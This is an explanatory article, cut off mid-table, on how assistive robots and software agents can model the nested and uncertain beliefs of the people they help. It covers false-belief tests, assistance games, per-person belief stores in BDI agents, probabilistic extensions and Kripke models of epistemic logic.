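# How assistive agents can represent the nested and uncertain beliefs of the people they help

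## What must an assistant represent about the person it helps?

An assistive agent is a machine or program that acts to further somebody else's aims, such as a robot that fetches things around a home, a coding tool that edits a programmer's files or a chatbot with access to a calendar. The person it helps acts and asks for help based on what they believe, which may be wrong or out of date. An agent that tracks only the facts and the person's wishes will therefore sometimes misinterpret what they do. Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and other mental states to others and to predict their actions from them. Artificial intelligence researchers have adopted the term and many of the tests psychologists use for this ability.

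Requests that rest on a wrong premise are common in practice. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined real sessions between programmers and coding agents for *BASIS*, a benchmark for assistants whose users hold mistaken beliefs. They judged about 47% of the instructions incomplete or incorrect for the underlying task, and the agents noticed the problem and adapted in only 19.1% of those cases. The 47% includes instructions that were merely incomplete, so it is not a rate of false belief. In one example, a programmer sees the error "ModuleNotFoundError", concludes that a software package is missing and asks the agent to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment, so reinstalling the package follows the instruction without fixing the error.

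### Ana, the keys and the charger

Ana's keys and phone charger were both in a drawer. While she was out of the room, her household assistant moved the keys to a bowl. She comes back and walks to the drawer.

Four different things bear on what the assistant should do now:

- **The state of the world.** The keys are in the bowl and the charger is in the drawer.
- **Ana's goal.** She may want the keys or the charger.
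- **Ana's belief about the world.** Nobody told her about the move, so she probably thinks that both things are in the drawer. About the keys she then has a false belief, one that does not match the world as it is.
- **Ana's belief about the assistant.** She has some view of what it knows and what it is trying to do.

The last item affects how Ana interprets the assistant's behavior. If she thinks it knows where the keys are and can see that she wants them, she will take its silence as a sign that the drawer is the right place, but she will infer nothing from its silence if she thinks it doesn't know where they are.

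A belief about another belief is nested, and its order is the number of beliefs nested inside it. The assistant's belief that Ana thinks the keys are in the drawer is first-order. Its belief that Ana thinks the assistant thinks so too is second-order. A nested belief can be wrong even when the person it describes is right about the facts. Suppose the keys were moved from the drawer to the bowl, and Ana saw this through the doorway without the assistant noticing her. Ana knows the keys are in the bowl, but the assistant still believes she thinks they are in the drawer.

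An assistant must represent a person's goal to judge which of their false beliefs call for help. If Ana wants only the charger, she can be wrong about the keys and still get it. In *MindHelper* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, the robot should stay silent about a person's false belief until the belief blocks what the person is doing. In its example, the robot fetches an apple from the refrigerator only when a man called David cannot find it because he is wrong about where it is. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) describes a robot that keeps its own model of the room and estimates the person's. The robot lists the objects whose position in its own model is too far from any object of the same kind in the person's model. A language model then picks out those that matter for the person's current activity, and the robot mentions only these.

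### The false-belief tests

The standard test of whether someone can keep another person's belief apart from the facts comes from developmental psychology, where Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published it in 1983. *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) retells a version in which a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a kitchen cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. When Maxi returns, the experimenter asks the child being tested where Maxi will look. The right answer is the cupboard. Maxi's belief has to be false because, if it were true, the child could answer correctly from their own knowledge without considering what Maxi believes.

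Wimmer and Perner told two such stories to children aged three to nine. According to their abstract, reproduced in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* entry, none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the right place in both stories, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. Forgetting explains little of this, because the four- to six-year-olds had forgotten where the object had been in only about 20% of their errors. Later in the stories, the main character wanted either to mislead a rival about the object or to tell a friend the truth. Of the children who had passed the first question, 85% also understood that he would send the friend to the old place and the rival to the new one, where the object really was. To predict what he would say, they had to combine his intention with his mistaken belief.

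Younger children typically say that Maxi will look where the chocolate really is, rather than guessing at random. Wellman and colleagues pooled 178 studies and found that preschoolers moved from below chance to above chance as they grew older, across countries and versions of the task. The age difference persisted in simpler versions, although some psychologists had blamed the task's difficulty and expected the difference to vanish. Wellman and colleagues take this as evidence of a real change in how children understand belief.

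*Theory of Mind, Personal Epistemology, and Science Learning* (Kyriakopoulou and Vosniadou, 2020) describes the ice-cream story, a second-order test that Perner and Wimmer added in 1985. John knows that the ice-cream van has moved from the park to the church. Mary has also heard about the move, but John does not know that she has. A child hears the story and must say where John thinks Mary will go for ice cream. To answer correctly that he thinks she will go to the park, the child must set aside both where the van is and what Mary really believes, and reason from John's false belief about what Mary believes.

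Children start to pass second-order false belief tests one to three years after first-order ones, according to Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge (2017), in *Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks*. Their study used a story in which a child's wrong answer shows how the child reasoned. Murat leaves chocolate in a drawer, and his sister Ayla moves it to a toy box. Murat sees her do it through the window, but she does not notice him. Later their mother moves the chocolate to the TV stand while both children are away. The experimenter asks where Ayla thinks Murat will look. "Drawer" is correct, "toy box" is what Murat himself believes, and "TV stand" is where the chocolate really is. Of the answers from 72 five- and six-year-olds, 17% were correct. Among the wrong ones, 29% gave the real location and 65% gave Murat's own belief, so most of these children could reason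 about what one person believes but not about what another person thinks that belief is.

What a person believes about an object also depends on how they came across it. Huemer, Perner and Leahy (2017) note that children who pass the false-belief test at about four still struggle to understand this when they are older. Ana might have seen her keys in the bowl but thought they were a visitor's. She would then have a true belief about where those keys are, but would still go to the drawer for her own.

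An assistant that predicts Ana's movements only from its own stored facts will make the same error as the three-year-old. If it has recorded that the keys are in the bowl, it will expect Ana to go there when she wants them, even if she thinks they are somewhere else. Keeping a separate list of beliefs for each person would correct that prediction, but a list alone can't represent the assistant's uncertainty about what Ana believes.

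### One walk, several explanations

In the tests, the child knows the character's goal and must predict the action. An assistant usually sees the action, such as Ana walking to the drawer, and must find out why she did it.

| Ana wants | Ana believes | She walks to | Useful help |
|---|---|---|---|
| the keys | both things are in the drawer | the drawer | say where the keys are, or bring them |
| the charger | both things are in the drawer | the drawer | none |
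| the charger | the keys are in the bowl, the charger in the drawer | the drawer | none |
| the keys | the keys are in the bowl, the charger in the drawer | the bowl | none |

Three of the four combinations lead Ana to the drawer, and she needs help in only one of those three. If the assistant doesn't represent her beliefs and assumes that she sees the room as it is, only the last two rows remain. It would then confidently conclude from her walk to the drawer that she wants the charger, and would do nothing while she searched for keys that it had moved.

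People include beliefs when they explain such behaviour. In one experiment in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), participants saw an agent's choices, but not its preferences or whether its beliefs were accurate, and wrote their own explanations. Preferences and false beliefs both rated higher than inconsistency over time, and the paper's formal model matched participants on the three leading explanations.

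A longer stretch of behaviour can reveal both the goal and the belief. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) showed people an animated student looking for lunch. He can see a Korean food truck from his office door, but he walks past it and around a building to a second parking spot. He finds a Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one. Sixteen participants judged that he most wanted Mexican food and had wrongly believed that the Mexican truck was in the far spot, although no Mexican truck appears in the scene. Similarly, if Ana opens the drawer, pushes the charger aside and keeps looking, she almost certainly wants the keys. But by then she has already gone to some trouble that the assistant could have spared her.

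### Credence, possible worlds and Bayes' rule

When the evidence is unclear, the assistant needs a way to represent its uncertainty. A possible world is one complete way things might be, as far as some agent can tell. If two objects may each be in the drawer or the bowl, there are four possible worlds. A credence is a degree of belief, given as a probability between 0 and 1. Ana might have a credence of 0.9 in the world where both objects are in the drawer and divide the remaining 0.1 among the other three. Baker and colleagues represent the student's beliefs as probabilities over every possible arrangement of trucks and parking spots.

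The assistant can be certain that the keys are in the bowl and still be uncertain about what Ana believes. For example, it might have a credence of only 0.8 that she thinks they are in the drawer.

Bayes' rule specifies how credences should change when evidence arrives. For a hypothesis h and evidence e,

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e).

P(h) is the credence in the hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and P(e | h) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. P(e) is the sum of P(e | h) × P(h) over all the hypotheses, and dividing by it makes the new credences add up to 1. In Ana's case, each hypothesis is a pair of a goal and a belief. If two pairs make the walk to the drawer equally likely, seeing the walk leaves the ratio of their credences unchanged, so the assistant can only rely on what it thought before she moved to compare them.

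Even an informative action may not correct an assistant's mistaken belief about what a person wants. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac (2026) work through a case in which a human and a robot build one of two shapes, A or B, from blocks, and only the human knows which. At one point, the only good move towards A is to place a block at the side, while for B it is equally good to place a block at the side or on top. Suppose the robot starts with a credence of 1/4 in A, and the human, who wants A, places a block at the side. The probability of that move is 1 under A and 1/2 under B, so the robot's new credence in A is (1 × 1/4) / (1 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 3/4) = 0.4. Although the human has made the best possible move towards A, the robot still favours B and completes it. Lazarski and Fisac show that whenever the starting credence in A is below one third, neither of the human's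 two moves can prevent this.

Their remedy uses Ana's fourth item, the person's view of the assistant. A person who foresees how the robot will interpret each move can choose the more informative move, and a robot that expects this can draw a stronger conclusion from the same block. This assumes that the person is choosing moves to inform the robot, and other researchers have questioned how well such a robot copes with someone who is not trying to communicate.

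### Assistance games

The block task is an example of an assistance game, a model in which a human and an assistant share one reward function that only the human knows at the start. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trace the idea to two sources: the "hidden-goal MDPs" of Fern and colleagues in 2014, and Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The game has these parts:

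- a state of the world, s, which changes as the two players act;
- a hidden reward parameter, θ, which encodes the goal and which only the human observes;
- a human policy, which gives the probability of each human action in light of s and θ;
- an assistant policy, which gives the probability of each assistant action in light of the states and actions so far, but not θ;
- a shared reward, R(s, a, a′; θ), which depends on the state, the human's action a, the assistant's action a′ and the goal.

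Solving the game means finding the pair of policies with the highest expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. For Ana, s would include where the keys and the charger are, and θ would represent which of them she wants. Both players might earn a point when she is holding the item she wants and lose a little for each step she takes. The assistant gains nothing by merely appearing helpful, and it has a reason to find out what she wants.

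Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the game reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of making decisions over time when the state of the world is only partly visible. For the pair to act optimally, the assistant needs to track only the current state and its own credences about θ. Laidlaw and colleagues have since applied the approach to a building game in Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals. With their assistant, a simulated human player needed 158 building actions on average, compared with 200 alone, and finished more of the house. Real players also needed fewer actions with the assistant.

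Assistance games therefore handle uncertainty about the goal well, but they don't handle Ana's mistake well. In the standard form, both players observe the current state at every step, so Ana would know about the bowl. A human policy that depends on s and θ sends her to the bowl if she wants the keys, and the assistant draws the same wrong conclusion about the charger as before. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) explicitly assume that "the human is a full information agent" and use this assumption to exponentially reduce the computation needed to solve the game.

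Allowing for human error in a general way does not fix this. Many models let the person choose worse actions with some small probability. Ana's walk to the drawer would then count as a mistake, no likelier than a walk to another wrong place at the same distance, even though it is exactly what a careful person would do with her information. The assistant needs a human policy that depends on Ana's belief instead of the true state, and an account of how that belief changes with what she sees and hears. This extension makes the problem harder to solve, because the reduction to a manageable POMDP relies on θ being the only thing that one player knows and the other does not. Once Ana also has private observations, the problem moves towards the general class of cooperative games with private information, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note is far harder.

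A person can also be wrong about the assistant itself. Developers commonly train AI systems on people's ratings of the systems' behaviour, and a rater who misunderstands what the system did will give misleading ratings. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes to model what the rater believes happened, as a list of features and their strengths, and to use that model to interpret the rating. The paper proves that under certain conditions this removes the ambiguity about what the rater wants. It also says that exact models of this kind are unrealistic, because nobody has a full list of the features people use, so it looks for broader models that are flexible enough to cover whatever the rater's true beliefs might imply.

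## Why is a store of facts not enough?

The simplest way to give an assistant beliefs is to have it keep a list of statements it takes to be true. This list, called a belief store, has no probabilities and no structure for representing other minds. Programmers have built agents around belief stores since the 1980s, mostly in the belief-desire-intention (BDI) tradition, which borrows its vocabulary from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people plan. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) describes the three parts of a BDI agent. Beliefs are the agent's view of the world, which may be partial or inaccurate. Desires are the states of the world it aims at, and intentions are the desires it is actively pursuing, usually by selecting a plan that a programmer wrote in advance.

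### What an entry looks like

AgentSpeak is a BDI programming language, and Jason is a widely used interpreter for it. In Jason, the household assistant's store, or belief base, might contain these entries:

- `in(keys, bowl)[source(percept)]`
- `in(charger, drawer)[source(self)]`
- `~in(keys, drawer)[source(self)]`
- `late(bus)[source(ana)]`

The annotation in square brackets records whether an entry came from the sensors, the agent's own reasoning or a message from somebody else. The tilde is strong negation, which means the agent believes the statement is false. If the store instead contained nothing about the keys and the drawer, the assistant would have no belief either way, and a plan can test for that case separately.

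In each cycle, Jason compares the sensor data with the entries marked as percepts, adds whatever is new and deletes whatever is no longer sensed. An assistant that turns away from the bowl therefore loses its entry about the keys, unless the programmer has told it to keep a note of its own. Agiollo and Omicini's general account includes a belief revision function that stops new percepts from contradicting old beliefs. Vezina and Esfandiari (2022) point out in *Epistemic Reasoning in Jason* that Jason leaves this to the programmer. Without suitable rules, the same store can list the keys as being in both the drawer and the bowl.

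A source annotation records who told the assistant something, not what that person believes. If Ana tells the assistant that the keys are in the drawer, Jason can store `in(keys, drawer)[source(ana)]`. This entry is one of the assistant's own beliefs, so a plan that looks up the keys will use it. Ana may have changed her mind since she spoke, and the store has no record of what she believes but never mentioned.

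### One store per person

An obvious repair is to give each person a store of their own and fill it only with what that person could have seen. Cynthia Breazeal's group at MIT did this for Leonardo, a humanoid robot. Breazeal, Berlin and colleagues (2006), in *Using perspective taking to learn from ambiguous demonstrations*, describe the procedure, which runs at every time step:

1. The robot collects its observations and updates its own store.
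2. It discards observations of anything the person cannot see, because the thing lies outside a cone in front of them or behind a known obstacle.
3. It converts the remaining observations to the person's point of view.
4. It passes them to a second copy of its belief system, which updates the person's store.

If O is the set of the robot's observations, the second copy receives

O′ = { P(o) | o ∈ O and V(o) = 1 },

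where V(o) is 1 if the person can see what was observed and 0 if not, and P converts positions to the person's frame of reference. Simply tagging the robot's own entries as "visible to the person" would be cheaper, but it would cover only what the person can see now. The second copy also has a memory, so an object stays in the person's store after it leaves their view.

This is enough for a first-order false-belief test. In Ana's case the two stores develop as follows:

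| Event | Assistant's own store | Ana's store |
|---|---|---|
| Ana is in the room | keys in drawer, charger in drawer | keys in drawer, charger in drawer |
| Ana leaves and the assistant moves the keys | keys in bowl, charger in drawer | keys in drawer, charger in drawer |
| Ana returns but cannot see into the drawer or the bowl | keys in bowl, charger in drawer | keys in drawer, charger in drawer |

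To predict where Ana will look for her keys, the assistant consults her store and answers "the drawer".

*An Embodied Cognition Approach to Mindreading Skills for Socially Intelligent Robots* (Breazeal, Gray and Berlin, 2009) describes how the robot Leonardo uses the two stores to decide how to help. In one task, an actor watches an experimenter put cookies in box A and chips in box B. The actor leaves, the experimenter swaps the snacks, and the actor comes back and tries to open box A. Leonardo looks up box A in the store of the actor's beliefs, finds cookies there and infers that the actor wants cookies. It then uses the store of its own beliefs to work out how the actor can get some. It can point to box B, or use a remote control to open another box that contains the same kind of cookies.

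Twenty people also did the tasks, with a supply of matching snacks that they could hand over. In the swap task, 14 of them gave the actor the right snack and three gave the wrong one. In another task, two actors tried to open the same box, but only one of them had seen the swap. Here 14 people gave the right snack to the mistaken actor and 13 to the informed one. Leonardo opened the correct box every time. It had advantages over the people, since ten motion-capture cameras tracked reflective markers on the actors and objects, while several participants said they had trouble remembering where everything was and who believed what. The result is good evidence that two or three separate stores are sufficient for these tasks, but little evidence of how Leonardo would do in an ordinary kitchen.

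Robots at LAAS, a laboratory in Toulouse, work on the same principle. A component called SPARK derives facts from the geometry of the scene, such as which objects each person can see, and a knowledge base called ORO keeps a separate set of these facts for each agent. *When the robot puts itself in your shoes* (Warnier et al., 2012) uses such models to reason about where people believe objects are. *A framework for endowing an interactive robot with reasoning capabilities* (Milliez et al., 2014) describes how SPARK tracks the state of the world and handles hypotheses about it. Both groups' robots can deal with first-order false beliefs. In later work from the laboratory, Lemaignan, Warnier and colleagues (2017) had the robot reason about whether the person is watching it, and *Users’ Belief Awareness in Reinforcement Learning-based Situated Human-Robot Dialogue Management* (Ferreira, Milliez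 et al., 2015) made the user's beliefs available to the program that manages the robot's side of the conversation.

Per-person stores therefore solve the problem that the false-belief test poses. They run into five other problems in Ana's home.

### Every chain of minds needs its own store

Suppose Ana lives with Ben. The assistant needs one store for its own beliefs and one each for Ana's and Ben's. At the second order it needs four more: what Ana thinks the assistant believes, what Ana thinks Ben believes, and the same two for Ben's view of the others. Each of these four again branches in two, so the total up to the third order is 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15. For n agents and chains up to order k, the number of stores is

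1 + (n − 1) + (n − 1)² + … + (n − 1)ᵏ.

With five agents and k = 3, the formula gives 85. It assumes that nobody is mistaken about their own beliefs, so "Ana thinks that Ana thinks" needs no store.

A computer can easily store fifteen short lists, but filling them correctly is harder. Ana's store needs a filter for what Ana saw, while the store for Ben's view of Ana needs a filter for what Ben saw Ana see. If Ben moves the keys while Ana watches unnoticed through the doorway, the move belongs in Ana's store but not in the store for Ben's view of her. Each further order adds another layer to the filter. Dissing and Bolander use logic instead in *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, but they accept that nested stores could work up to a fixed depth. All the earlier robots and virtual characters they surveyed stopped at the first order.

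One LAAS system did go further, with nested entries that its designers spelled out by hand. Clodic, Ransan and colleagues, in *A management of mutual belief for human-robot interaction*, give the robot four kinds of entry about a fact p:

- the robot believes p;
- the robot believes that the human believes p;
- the robot believes that the human believes that the robot believes p;
- the robot believes that the human believes that the robot believes that the human believes p.

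These are the four stores that the formula gives for two agents and k = 3. Agents fill them in by communicating. Rackham, a museum guide robot, can detect a visitor's face, but the visitor can't tell that it has. If Rackham shows its camera picture with a square around the face, and the visitor looks at the screen, Rackham can add the entries about what the visitor now believes. Clodic and colleagues start from a definition of mutual belief with infinitely many levels and keep only the first four. Emiliano Lorini's belief bases are more systematic, because an entry in them can itself be about another agent's belief.

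### Ana knows where the keys are, but the assistant does not

Now suppose Ana puts the keys away herself while the assistant is in another room. The assistant has good reason to believe that she knows where they are, although it doesn't know itself. If Ben asks for the keys, the assistant should ask Ana.

No list of facts in Ana's store expresses this. If the assistant adds "the keys are in the drawer", it is guessing, and "the keys are in the bowl" is no better. If it adds nothing, her store is the same as that of someone who has no idea where the keys are, and the assistant has no reason to ask her. It could add the single statement "the keys are in the drawer or in the bowl", but a person who believes only this does not know which. The two cases are easy to tell apart in symbols. Let B stand for "Ana believes that", d for "the keys are in the drawer" and b for "the keys are in the bowl".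 The assistant wants to record

B(d) or B(b),

and the entry in her store amounts to

B(d or b).

A programmer can record that Ana knows where the keys are by adding a special entry such as `knows_place(ana, keys)` to the assistant's own store, but the entry is just a label. When the assistant later finds the keys in the bowl, it should conclude that Ana believes they are there, but it will do so only if somebody has written a rule for that label. The programmer needs further rules for what Ana knows about who is at home, when the bus leaves and everything else.

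The assistant could also keep two complete versions of the situation. The keys are in the drawer in one version and in the bowl in the other, and Ana's store has the correct place in each. She therefore knows where the keys are in both versions, but the assistant cannot tell which version is real. Each version is a possible world, so the assistant is no longer using a list of facts.

### An entry is either there or not

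Ana may have glanced back as she left the room, or heard the keys land in the bowl. The assistant might then think there is only a 0.3 probability that she is wrong about where they are. With a plain store of facts, it must record either that she is right or that she is wrong, and it will presumably choose the likelier entry, that she is right, and stay silent.

Staying silent can be the wrong decision. Suppose Ana wants the keys, and telling her where they are causes her one unit of annoyance but saves her five units of searching if she is wrong about their location. If p is the assistant's credence that she is wrong, the average benefit of speaking is 5p − 1. The assistant should speak whenever p is above 0.2, so at 0.3 it should tell her.

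Leonardo stores a confidence value with each perceived feature and leaves out weak observations. But the filter that decides what the person saw returns only 0 or 1, and the robot traces a person's action to broader goals only as long as each step has a single candidate. Breazeal and colleagues mention someone opening a box with several things in it, and Ana at her drawer is the same kind of case. Leonardo could work out that she wants to open the drawer, but not how likely it is that she wants the keys. Breazeal and colleagues leave "multiple, probabilistic hypotheses" to future work.

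Adding one number to each entry in Ana's store would not be enough to represent both Ana's uncertainty and the assistant's uncertainty about her beliefs. "Keys in drawer: 0.7" could mean that Ana is 70% sure, or that the assistant is 70% sure that Ana has no doubt. In the first case, she might check the bowl on her way. In the second, she will either go straight to the drawer or already think the keys are elsewhere.

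### Evidence about the goal does not reach the belief

Leonardo uses what a person can see to determine their store, and uses the store to interpret their actions, but it never uses the actions to update the store. Suppose the robot knows that Ana wants her keys, and she walks straight towards the bowl. An observer would conclude that somebody, perhaps Ben, has told her about the move. But if the robot filters facts by sight, Ana's store will place the keys in the drawer until she is close enough to see into the bowl. Until then, her walk won't match anything the robot expects.

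Adding probabilities would not solve this if goals and beliefs stayed in separate records. Suppose the assistant starts with a credence of 1/4 in each of the four combinations of goal and belief in the earlier table of Ana's walk. Her walk to the drawer rules out only the last combination, so the assistant's credence in each of the other three rises to 1/3. Its credence that she wants the keys is now 1/3, and its credence that she thinks they are in the drawer is 2/3.

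Then she says, "I need my keys." Only one combination of goal and belief is left, so the assistant can be certain that she thinks the keys are in the drawer. If it had kept only the two separate probabilities, her remark would have raised the probability that she wants her keys from 1/3 to 1 but left the probability that she thinks they are in the drawer at 2/3, because separate probabilities don't record which goals go with which beliefs.

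### A deleted entry leaves a gap

Ana opens the drawer and sees that her keys are not there. The assistant deletes "keys in drawer" from its store of her beliefs, but that deletion alone doesn't let it predict where she will look next.

The store of Ana's beliefs contains only one place for her keys, so the assistant can't use it to predict where she will look next if they aren't there. She probably has a second guess, such as her coat pocket, and perhaps a third. If the assistant knew the order of her guesses, it could tell whether she was about to find the keys on her own or start searching the wrong room. The robot Leonardo keeps a history of each object's properties, but that history contains only what the person has seen, and Ana's next guess may be a place where she has never seen the keys.

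The gap also affects the assistant's own beliefs, and it is not limited to stores of facts. Dissing and Bolander say that the standard form of their logic also cannot model how someone recovers from a false belief, and that it would need an added ranking of the alternatives by plausibility.

### What stores do well

Per-person stores can still be a good choice for some assistants. Looking up an entry is fast, and Leonardo kept its stores up to date while people moved around in front of it. Because a person's store has the same format as the robot's own, the robot can find a false belief by comparing the two entry by entry. A developer who wonders why the assistant interrupted Ana can read both stores and find the entry that differed. Agiollo and Omicini list intelligibility and verifiability among the advantages that supporters claim for BDI agents in general.

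Many useful kinds of help require only first-order beliefs. Leonardo's four helping tasks could all be done with one store for each person present. The more recent robot in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* similarly compares its own model of a room with an estimate of the person's. Even Dissing and Bolander's robot, which can represent beliefs of any order, uses only a first-order comparison when it decides whether to tell someone where an object is. In a home with one resident, reliable sensors and requests that make the goal plain, the assistant may need only a second list for the resident's beliefs.

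### Adding possibility and probability to the belief base

Several researchers have kept the BDI framework but replaced the plain store of facts with a richer representation. Vezina and Esfandiari's extension of Jason lets a program query what the agent knows and what it considers possible. The programmer lists the values that an entry could take, such as the places where the keys might be, and gives rules about which values go together. The extension builds a set of possible worlds from these and removes any that contradict new information. The agent knows a statement if it is true in every remaining world, and considers it possible if it is true in at least one.

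The test case is a robot in a grid that has a map but does not know its own position. It senses an obstacle directly below it and open squares around it, which matches only two positions on the map. The shortest route to its target starts to the left from one position and to the right from the other. A plan can now move the robot in a direction that is possibly right, and never in one that the robot knows to be wrong. On a map with 2,500 positions, building the possible worlds took 14 seconds, an update 75 milliseconds and a query 16 milliseconds. The contest that the example was designed for allows four seconds per move, so the robot would miss the first three moves and then keep up.

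With this extension, the assistant can represent that it doesn't know where the keys are, but not that Ana does, because the model covers only one agent. The extension also partly fills the gap left by a deleted entry. When the agent withdraws a belief, the extension returns to the original worlds and applies the agent's remaining beliefs, so the other places become possible again. However, it doesn't rank those places, and the programmer must have listed them all in advance.

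Kwisthout and Dastani, in *Modelling Uncertainty in Agent Programming*, attach a number to each entry and interpret it with Dempster-Shafer theory, a generalisation of probability that separates uncertainty from ignorance. An entry such as `in(keys, drawer): 0.7` assigns 0.7 to the set of worlds where the keys are in the drawer and the remaining 0.3 to the set of all worlds. The 0.3 represents a lack of information, not evidence that the keys are elsewhere. Each statement's probability therefore has a range, which is 0.7 to 1 for the drawer and 0 to 0.3 for the bowl.

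Combining n entries in full produces up to 2ⁿ sets of worlds to track. Kwisthout and Dastani avoid this by calculating only the values a query needs, each of which is a simple product of the numbers in the store. Their proof requires that all the entries could be true together. Two entries that put the same keys in different places break this condition, and conflicting evidence is a known weakness of the theory. In a standard example, one witness is 99% sure that the murderer is Peter, another is 99% sure that it is Mary, and each gives Paul the remaining 1%. The usual rule for combining the testimonies makes Paul's guilt certain. The method gives the assistant degrees of belief but solves none of the other four problems.

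*Managing Different Sources of Uncertainty in a BDI Framework*, by Bauters, McAreavey and colleagues, extends CAN, a formal definition of how BDI agents run. The agent gives every possible world a weight and believes whatever is true in all the worlds with the highest weight. New information comes with a strength, which the agent adds to the weight of each world where the information is true. Suppose the keys could be in the drawer, the bowl or the coat pocket, with weights of 5, 2 and 0, so the agent believes they are in the drawer. It then learns, with strength 4, that they are not in the drawer. The weights become 5, 6 and 4, and the agent now believes the keys are in the bowl.

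The agent thus has degrees of belief and a record of what should replace a belief that turns out to be wrong. It only adds weights, so the order of the reports makes no difference. That works if the room has stayed the same, but if somebody has moved the keys between reports, an old sighting counts as much as a new one. Listing every world would take exponential space, so Bauters and colleagues identify a restricted language in which the agent can revise its beliefs efficiently. They also let it keep unrelated matters, such as the weather and the fuel in a car, in separate sets of worlds. G-JASON, another extension of Jason, also uses numbers. Vezina and Esfandiari grant that numbers can be more precise than their own approach, but point out that programmers often have no way to obtain them.

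All three extensions improve on the plain store by interpreting its entries as sets of possible worlds. In each, a world describes where the keys are but not what Ana believes about them. A programmer could run a separate copy for Ana, and with the weights from the CAN extension the assistant could then predict that she will try the bowl after the drawer. But the assistant would need another copy for each chain of minds, and it still could not record that Ana knows where the keys are when the assistant itself does not.

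## How can logic represent beliefs about beliefs?

Epistemic logic is the logic of knowledge and belief. Like the extensions of BDI agents, it uses possible worlds, but it adds arrows between them to show what each agent would consider possible in each world. With these arrows, one structure can represent the facts, Ana's beliefs about the facts, her beliefs about the assistant's beliefs, and so on to any order. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka wrote the field's founding book in 1962. Later researchers added a way to calculate how an action changes everyone's beliefs.

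### Worlds and arrows

The language starts from simple statements, such as d for "the keys are in the drawer" and b for "the keys are in the bowl". It combines them with "not", "and" and "or", and has a belief operator B_a for each agent a. If φ is a sentence of the language, so is B_a φ, which means "agent a believes that φ". Because φ can itself contain a belief operator, the language includes sentences such as B_Ana B_Asst d, "Ana believes that the assistant believes that the keys are in the drawer".

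A Kripke model determines which of these sentences are true. It consists of:

- a set of possible worlds, one of which is the actual world;
- for each world, the simple statements that are true in it;
- for each agent, arrows from each world to the worlds that the agent would consider possible there.

The sentence B_a φ is true in a world w if φ is true in every world that a's arrows lead to from w.

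After the assistant moves the keys while Ana is out, the model has two worlds. A loop is an arrow from a world to itself.

```
w1: keys in bowl (actual)  --- Ana --->  w2: keys in drawer

loop at w1: Assistant
loop at w2: Ana, Assistant
```

We evaluate the first-order sentence B_Ana d at w1 by following Ana's arrows from that world. The only one leads to w2, where the keys are in the drawer, so the sentence is true. Ana's belief is false, however, because d is false in w1.

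To evaluate the second-order sentence B_Ana B_Asst d, we follow Ana's arrow to w2 and then the assistant's arrow, which loops back to w2. The keys are in the drawer there, so this sentence is also true. Ana doesn't know that anything has happened, so she thinks the assistant shares her belief. Reversing the operators gives B_Asst B_Ana d, which is true as well because the assistant's arrow stays at w1 and Ana's then leads to w2. The assistant therefore correctly believes that Ana is mistaken.

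Each additional belief operator means following one more arrow, so the model can represent deeper nesting without growing, unlike separate stores. Before the assistant moved the keys, a single world with a loop for each agent was enough to represent that both believed the keys were in the drawer, that each believed the other believed this, and so on at every level. Logicians call this common belief.

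Kripke models can also represent that Ana knows where the keys are when the assistant does not. Suppose the keys are in the drawer in one world (d) and in the bowl in the other (b). Ana's only arrow from each world leads back to that world, while the assistant has arrows from each world to both. Ana believes d in the first world and b in the second, so "B_Ana d or B_Ana b" is true in both. The assistant therefore believes that sentence without believing either d or b. If it later finds the keys in the bowl, it removes the first world and can conclude that Ana believes they are there, without a programmer having to write a rule for this.

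An arrow is either present or absent, however, so the model cannot represent a credence of 0.3 that Ana is wrong.

### Belief and knowledge

Logicians usually require the arrows for belief to satisfy a set of conditions called KD45, after the names of four axioms:

- **K:** an agent who believes φ, and believes that φ implies ψ, also believes ψ.
- **D:** an agent never believes a contradiction. Each agent must have at least one arrow from every world.
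- **4:** an agent who believes something also believes that they believe it.
- **5:** an agent who does not believe something believes that they do not.

Fabiano (2021) explains in *Comprehensive Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning* that the standard logic of knowledge, S5, adds axiom T, under which whatever an agent knows is true. T requires every agent to have a loop at every world. In the model above, Ana has no loop at w1. If she had one, she would consider it possible that the keys are in the bowl, and she would no longer believe they are in the drawer. An S5 model therefore cannot represent a false belief.

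Knowledge and belief also differ in whether they pass from one agent to another, a point that Bolander, in *Seeing is Believing*, takes from Hintikka. If the assistant knows that Ana knows the keys are in the drawer, then it can know this too, because what Ana knows must be true. If it only believes that she believes this, it need not believe it itself. The opposite principle is that an agent assumes everyone else believes whatever it believes. An assistant with a single store of facts in effect works this way. Bolander shows that an agent with consistent beliefs cannot attribute a false belief to anyone if it adopts every belief it attributes to others, or if it attributes all its own beliefs to them.

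### How an action changes the model

A Kripke model describes one moment. Dynamic epistemic logic adds event models, which describe actions. It also adds an operation called product update, which combines an event model with the current Kripke model to produce the next Kripke model.

An event model has events where a Kripke model has worlds. Each event has a precondition, which must be true for the event to happen, and a postcondition, which lists the facts that the event changes. An arrow from event e to event f means that when e happens, the agent thinks it is f that is happening. When the assistant moves the keys unseen, two events are enough:

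| Event | What changes | The assistant thinks it is | Ana thinks it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| e1 (actual) | the keys go from the drawer to the bowl | e1 | e2 |
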